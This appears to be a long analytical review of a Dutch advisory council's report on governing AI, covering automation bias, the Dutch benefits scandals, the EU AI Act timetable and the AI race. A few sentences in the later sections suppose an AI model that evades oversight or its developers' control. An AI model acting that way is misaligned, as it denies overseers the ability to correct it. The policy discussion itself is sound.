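User behaviour is the other part of contextualisation. A hospital that is paid per treatment has a reason to reject a technology that makes treatments unnecessary, however well it works. When AI helps make decisions, the authors distinguish three arrangements. A human is *in the loop* if the system cannot decide without one, *on the loop* if the system decides and a person can intervene, and *out of the loop* if nobody is involved.

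Sheikh and colleagues warn that these categories can be misleading. People tend to follow a computer's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong (*automation bias*), and they start ignoring warnings when there are too many (*alert fatigue*). After years of checking a reliable program, a doctor checks it less carefully, and younger doctors may never learn to diagnose without it. This can lead to a dangerous period when the program is not yet good enough to decide alone, but the people who remain responsible can no longer correct it. Sheikh and colleagues focus on people who stop paying attention, and they do not consider systems that evade oversight.

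One of their examples is the Crime Anticipation System, which the Dutch police use to predict where crimes will occur. It sent officers to public parks to prevent car theft because cars tend to be stolen where people gather, even though cars are not allowed in the parks. An officer with common sense would ignore such advice. But the program may also find a real pattern that no officer would have thought of, so officers cannot simply dismiss whatever surprises them.

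Recommendation 4 is to develop training and certification for people who operate AI systems or are responsible for them. The authors compare this to electricity, which everyone uses, though only electricians need a certificate to work on the wiring. Training should consist mostly of practice and include refresher courses and emergency procedures, and users should learn when to call in an expert.

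The parks example is a weak argument for licensing, since even an untrained officer would know that parks contain no cars. Plausible errors are more dangerous. Suppose a program keeps sending patrols to one neighbourhood because earlier patrols recorded more crime there. A trained officer may suspect this, but can confirm it only if somebody collects comparable data elsewhere. Licences also suit systems with a defined purpose much better than general chatbots, which an official may use for many different tasks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 partly adopts the idea. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not create a personal licence.

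### Who has a say

Engagement gives the people affected by AI a say in its use. A certificate can make a police officer better at using a program, but it gives no influence to the people who live where the officer patrols. A hospital that consults nurses so that a new system fits their work is practising contextualisation. It moves to engagement when nurses and patients take part because the system affects them, and they may conclude that they want it on different terms or not at all. Sheikh and colleagues consider this valuable in itself, even when it doesn't improve the technology.

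They expect a new technology to reinforce existing power at first, because large companies and governments have the money and staff to adopt it before others do and decide what it is for. By the time other groups can influence it, equipment and working methods already suit the first users. In the 1810s, English textile workers known as Luddites destroyed machines their employers had installed. The machines worked, but the workers had no vote and the owners would not listen to them. The authors credit the Luddites with slowing mechanisation and building the solidarity from which trade unions grew.

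Elsewhere, the book calls the Luddites a symbol of "inordinate fears" about unemployment, but adds that they had a point. Both can be true, because industrialisation created many new jobs in the long run, but these were little help to a weaver who had lost his own.

AI can reinforce inequality without anyone intending it. In 2020, when lockdowns prevented final school exams in the United Kingdom, the authorities used an algorithm to determine grades. It gave great weight to each school's past results, so it lowered the grades of pupils at state schools far more than those of pupils at private schools. It particularly disadvantaged pupils at schools that had recently improved.

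The authors place responses to AI on a spectrum from violent resistance to groups adopting AI for their own purposes, and sort them into resistance, monitoring and co-operation.

**Resistance.** In 2021 the authors saw no violent movement against AI itself, perhaps because people cannot see it. They suggested that people might instead oppose physical things, such as computers and robots, or the companies involved. This is roughly what happened with data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, Political Wire reported. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mentioned electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news organisation Capital B.

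These votes gave residents real power over the building, but no say over what the models running inside it do. A company that loses in one town can also try another.

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a Dutch program that linked 17 types of data to estimate how likely a person was to be committing benefit fraud. A coalition of civil society organisations and individuals sued the state, arguing that officials used SyRI mainly in neighbourhoods they already regarded as problem areas. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the intrusion on privacy was out of proportion to the aim of detecting fraud, and the government stopped using SyRI.

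The childcare benefits scandal, a separate affair, shows the harm that can result when criticism comes too late. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to pick out suspect claims, and it gave higher risk scores to people with dual nationality and to low-income households. Officials could blacklist a family, stop its payments and demand repayment over an administrative error. Thousands of parents fell deep into debt. Journalists made the affair a political scandal in 2018, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021, ten months before the council published its advice.

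Many parents had gone to court, but for years the judges upheld the demands for repayment. Each parent could contest only a single decision, whereas the SyRI coalition had the expertise to challenge a whole system. The authors see the same problem in the law more generally, because it mostly protects individuals, while AI sorts people into groups.

**Co-operation.** At the University of Montreal, ethicists, lawyers and AI experts drafted seven principles for responsible AI and invited comments. Five hundred academics, members of the public and other interested parties responded in writing or at meetings. The resulting Montreal Declaration of 2018 has ten principles, including sustainable development. Nobody has to comply with it, however, and the WRR considers such lists of values provisional. The WRR would also like more groups to use AI for their own ends, which it found to be rare in 2021.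 Chatbots have since made this much easier, although the companies that supply them set the terms.

### Capacity and feedback

Recommendation 5 is to help civil society organisations extend their work into the digital domain, and AI in particular. Digital rights groups already understood the subject, but most organisations for tenants, patients or people in poverty did not. The authors propose grants, training and partnerships between the two kinds of organisation. They also want government to involve interest groups in AI policy from an early stage. They count only four representatives of civil society in the group of 52 AI experts that the European Commission set up in 2018.

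The AI Act provides for an advisory forum in which civil society sits alongside industry and academia. This meets part of recommendation 5, but the Act does not fund groups such as tenants' unions to hire people who understand algorithms. More capacity would also not settle what happens when a well-informed group says no. The authors want government to consult such groups but do not propose giving them a veto, so the recommendation would give them less influence than voters had in the data-centre referendums.

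Recommendation 6 is to ensure effective feedback loops between developers, users and the people who experience AI in practice. One loop runs from users, such as teachers or police officers, to developers. Another includes the pupils or suspects whom the system affects. Sheikh and his co-authors want to make feedback compulsory for AI in government. Feedback can be difficult to obtain. If a recruitment algorithm rejects a candidate, nobody finds out how that person would have done in the job. If an algorithm advises on a pupil's level of schooling, it may take years to see whether the advice was right, and the result may still be ambiguous, since the pupil may simply have worked harder later.

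Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must keep collecting data on how the systems perform in use, and organisations that use them must report serious incidents. These duties cover much of the feedback loop between users and developers. People affected by a system can complain to a regulator and, for some decisions, demand an explanation. These rights help, but the person harmed has to start the process.

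## Regulation and positioning: rules at home and relations abroad

Sheikh and colleagues pay particular attention to the timing of regulation. They expect government's role to grow as AI spreads, as it did with railways, cars and electricity, but they worry that by then government will have little left to decide.

### When to make rules

David Collingridge described the *Collingridge dilemma* in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, legislators could change it easily, but they have an information problem because they don't know its effects and so can't tell what to change. Once the effects are visible, they have a power problem because so many people and companies depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

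The internet went through both stages. Its engineers designed it for a small group of research institutions that largely trusted one another, so they did not build in a general way to check who was sending a message. Nobody could have known how much this would matter once banks and shops went online. Changing the basic design now requires network operators worldwide to cooperate, and even uncontroversial changes take decades. Engineers published a new address system in 1998 because the old one was running out of addresses, yet about half of Google's users still connect through the old one.

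Sheikh and colleagues find the dilemma somewhat simplistic because government is never the only party steering a technology. Companies, users and designers influence it from the start. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that software works like a rule, since a platform's filter determines what people can post, much as a law would. If government waits, others will make the choices. At some point one design wins and people stop discussing the alternatives, which Sheikh and colleagues call *closure*. Around 1900 electric cars still competed with petrol cars, but a few decades later hardly anyone considered them.

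Their answer is to begin with flexible instruments and move to binding ones before closure. Courts and legislators can first clarify existing law. In 1921, for example, the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether taking electricity was theft, because the law on theft referred to removing goods. Guidelines and codes of conduct are also quick to write and easy to withdraw. Courts, regulators and members of parliament then report where these fall short.

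The authors do not expect self-regulation to be enough. Companies with the most controversial products tend not to sign codes, and nobody can force them to. Medical ethics works better because doctors share the goal of helping patients and answer to a profession that can punish them. AI developers have neither a common goal nor a comparable profession.

This is a sensible order, but it only works if government can recognise closure before it happens. The authors say the opportunity may last for years or be very short, but offer no way to tell which. Their examples, such as VHS's victory over Betamax, are clear only in hindsight. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its release, and a parliament needs much longer than that to pass a law.

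### A broader agenda

The council also wanted government to regulate more than the technology itself. Cars required governments to plan roads and towns as well as set rules on brakes. The authors expect AI to require similar decisions about what they call the *digital living environment*. They identify three structural issues that rules for individual applications will not address.

The first is surveillance. Many companies earn money by tracking people, and AI makes the data they collect more valuable. Each doorbell camera or advertising profile may be legal, but together they can leave people with few places where they aren't observed.

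Public bodies also depend on private suppliers. A review for two Dutch universities found that Google considered itself solely in charge of the metadata on their staff and students, and could change the terms without asking. Companies that supply software to Dutch municipalities often decide how to interpret national rules in that software, so a company may in effect decide a public policy question for every municipality that buys its product.

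Finally, power is concentrated in a few American companies that own much of the data and computing capacity AI needs. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Google used their control over access to markets to keep competitors out. Governments have broken up such companies before, as when AT&T, once the largest company in the world, was split into eight smaller ones.

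Recommendation 7 is to link AI regulation to a discussion about how to organise the digital living environment, and to set a broad legislative agenda. The model for this is a 1998 Dutch policy paper on the "information superhighway", which combined goals for internet law with a plan for achieving them. Recommendation 8 is to use legislation to steer surveillance and data collection, the unequal relationship between public and private interests, and the concentration of power. The authors want government to build core digital facilities itself where necessary, stop favouring large technology companies in its purchasing, and speed up competition law reform.

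The European Union has since acted on part of this by adopting the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act in 2022, which impose special duties on the largest platforms. Surveillance is harder to address, partly because the council's own advice contains a tension. The council admires France's central medical databases as a foundation for AI in healthcare, but it also wants to halt the largely unfocused collection and reuse of data. Recommendation 8 gives no test for deciding which databases are worth the risk.

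### The European AI Act

The AI Act, still a draft when the council reported, sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Sheikh and colleagues welcomed this because the same technique can be harmless in a refrigerator and dangerous in a car. But sorting by use works badly for a language model that can write a poem or assess a job applicant.

Legislators therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the final law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Developers must document these models, inform companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations.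 Developers must test these models, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The 2025 European code of practice that accompanies these duties lists loss of control over a model among the risks that developers must assess. In 2021 the council had treated a similar idea, hostile AI, as a myth.

In 2026 an EU package known as the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but left the content of those duties unchanged, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

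| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the European Commission's AI Office, and rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in recruitment |
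| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The package also simplifies obligations for smaller organisations and tightens restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU has only given itself more time.

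The delay was partly due to the technical standards not being ready. Sheikh and colleagues had pointed out in 2021 that much of the regulation of high-risk AI would fall to standards organisations, where companies have more influence than interest groups. The delay also makes the power problem worse. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. An employer therefore has 16 more months to install recruitment software that may never have to comply.

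### Rules for the most capable models

Many people who worry about advanced AI want rules based on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that an American agency license models above a certain level of capability. Others have called for a pause in training stronger models. The AI Act partly meets these demands, since it requires tests but no permission before release.

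The council's agenda would not address a danger that arises before a model reaches the public. A company could train a model that helps people make biological weapons, or that evades its developers' control, without violating anyone's privacy or dominating any market. Breaking up large companies might even increase this danger by creating more competitors, each with a reason to hurry.

Rules for the most capable models would miss most of the harm the council described. The Dutch tax authority's risk-scoring algorithm was tiny by today's standards, so it would have needed no licence, passed any test for dangerous capabilities, and been unaffected by a pause on larger models. Licensing could also entrench large companies, which can best afford the paperwork. A pause gives legislators time, but it resolves the information problem only if researchers use that time to learn more.

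The disagreement is about whether government can safely learn from mistakes. Sheikh and colleagues expect unknown risks to emerge once people use AI on a large scale, and want error registers and early-warning systems to catch them. This approach worked for cars because each accident was limited and legislators could respond to the pattern, but it is a poor method for accidents that nobody can reverse. A government that thinks such accidents are possible needs tests before release for the few models that might cause them, and it still needs the council's agenda for everything else.

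### Is there an AI race?

Positioning concerns a country's competitiveness and security relative to other countries. The council treats it as a separate task because one government cannot solve some problems alone, such as control over chips. Sheikh and colleagues assess a country's strength in AI by its research, data, hardware, companies and government support. In 2021 they regarded the United States and China as the two leaders and a lack of large technology platforms as Europe's main weakness.

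Experts disagreed about whether China or the United States would lead in AI. The investor Kai-Fu Lee favoured China because its companies had more data about consumers, while the researcher Jeffrey Ding favoured the United States because of its specialised chips. Chips have mattered more so far, because they became scarce, while developers trained language models largely on internet text, which was available in both countries.

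The authors give four reasons for rejecting the idea of a race:

- One country's gain need not be another's loss. Those that adopt a technology well can benefit as much as those that invent it.
- Countries want different things from AI, so there is no common finishing line.
- Protecting rights can help innovation, as safety rules did with the car.
- No country has managed to keep a system technology within its borders.

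They accept that the race metaphor fits military power better, since one army's advantage is another's disadvantage. They also cite Nick Bostrom's warning that a close race rewards whoever spends least on safety. Their four reasons do not answer this warning, because two governments that each believe they are in a race will cut corners on safety even if neither can win permanently.

### What the satellites show

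Sheikh and colleagues use American satellites to argue that nationalising a technology backfires. Congress restricted satellite exports out of fear of Chinese espionage, and the American share of the market for satellite components fell from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999. But the strict law took effect only in March 1999, so it cannot have caused most of the fall. The book's chronology is also confused, as it places a 1989 decision after a 1998 report.

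Customers such as DaimlerChrysler Aerospace in Germany and Telesat in Canada dropped American suppliers because deliveries had become uncertain. This shows how controls can harm the country that imposes them, but the market figures are weak evidence of how large the harm was. Measuring it would require following the American share after 1999 and separating the effect of the law from that of growing foreign competition.

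Encryption is a better precedent. For years the United States rarely allowed companies to export strong encryption, but the knowledge spread anyway, American exporters lost business, and the government lifted most controls around 2000. AI methods spread in much the same way, but advanced chips don't, because making them requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The precedent therefore suggests that controls on AI software are more likely to fail than controls on chips.

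### Could a lead last?

None of these precedents covers AI that speeds up its own development. If one country is nine months ahead of another and its AI then makes its research four times faster, it will make as much progress in the next nine months as it would have made in three years at the original pace. Its rival will only have reached the point where the leader started, so the gap will have grown from nine months of research at that pace to three years.

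The rival may now get the same acceleration and remain nine months behind on the calendar. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use those months to hold the rival back, for instance through cyberattacks or an overwhelming military advantage. The leader might also run into diminishing returns or have its model stolen. Still, self-improving AI could produce a lasting winner in a way that electricity never could, and the council can't rule this out with its historical argument.

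American policy has wavered between the two views. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Netherlands, which had already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, added restrictions on some older ones in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. Its founder had said his main problem was the chip embargo, not money. The controls apparently slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. A year later the US Commerce Department relaxed its policy and began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case.

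The two governments have also started to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December, while China's account said that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.

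### From nation to network

Recommendation 9 is to strengthen Dutch competitiveness through "AI diplomacy", especially within the EU. This diplomacy covers joint research, commercial projects, legislation, ethical guidelines and technical standards. A country that gets its standards adopted abroad gives its companies a head start. Chinese companies, for example, have proposed international standards for surveillance equipment that match products they already sell.

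The authors take Airbus and the Galileo satellite system as models for European cooperation. They also had hopes for Gaia-X, a Franco-German project for shared cloud and data infrastructure. Results in cloud computing have been disappointing, with European providers holding only about 15 per cent of their home market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Cooperation gives a small country more influence, but it does not by itself produce a competitive supplier.

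Recommendation 10 is to develop the knowledge needed to defend the Netherlands in the AI age, in particular against "information war" and the export of "digital dictatorship". Information war includes deepfakes and political messages tailored to individuals. Digital dictatorship refers to regimes that use AI to watch their people cheaply. East Germany's secret police needed a vast network of informants, whereas software can now search camera images and messages for a whole population. The aim is to keep such technology out of the Netherlands and to prevent Dutch companies from supplying it. In 2020 Amnesty International reported that a Dutch company, Noldus, had sold software that analyses facial expressions to China's Ministry of Public Security.

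Sheikh continued to work on this task in *European Digital Sovereignty: A Layered Approach* (2022), which treats digital technology as a stack of layers and considers Europe's position in each. This is more useful than asking whether Europe is "sovereign", because a single policy cannot suit every layer. The Netherlands, for example, has great influence over chipmaking through ASML, but American companies dominate its cloud market. The approach also shows the limits of moving "from nation to network". A network gives a country influence only if it has something the others need, so Europe has to build some strengths before it can bargain.

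### Who coordinates the work

The cabinet had also asked the council whether existing policy instruments were adequate. In their letter to the prime minister, Prins and colleagues called for a more solid policy infrastructure, starting with an AI coordination centre. The centre would connect government organisations, collect knowledge, support policymaking and alert politicians to new developments. In slides about the advice, Prins and colleagues added that the centre could publish an annual "State of AI in the Netherlands" and help parliament's digital affairs committee prepare its debates.

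The centre would have no power to make policy, so the council wanted to tie it to a ministerial sub-council, where the relevant ministers discuss complicated subjects outside the full cabinet. Embedding AI takes decades, so it helps that a sub-council, unlike a ministerial committee, continues after a cabinet leaves office, as the Dutch trade publication Computable explains.

The council considered a separate ministry or AI regulator premature. A single authority would have to understand rules and practices in fields as different as healthcare and defence, and nobody yet knew which problems those fields shared.

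The government accepted the council's diagnosis more readily than this part of the advice, and adopted the term "system technology" in its 2024 policy paper on generative AI. But in December 2021, a month after the council reported, the new coalition did announce an algorithm regulator within the Dutch Data Protection Authority. It also appointed a state secretary for digitalisation. Since 2023 a department of the authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms and published regular reports on their risks.

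The AI Act has weakened the council's objection to a regulator, because every member state must now designate authorities to enforce the Act. The department also does some of the monitoring that the council intended for its centre, through its reports. However, a data protection authority must be independent of the ministers it supervises. It can warn them about an algorithm but cannot settle a dispute between two ministries or draw up their legislative agenda, which is why the council wanted the centre to answer to a sub-council of ministers.
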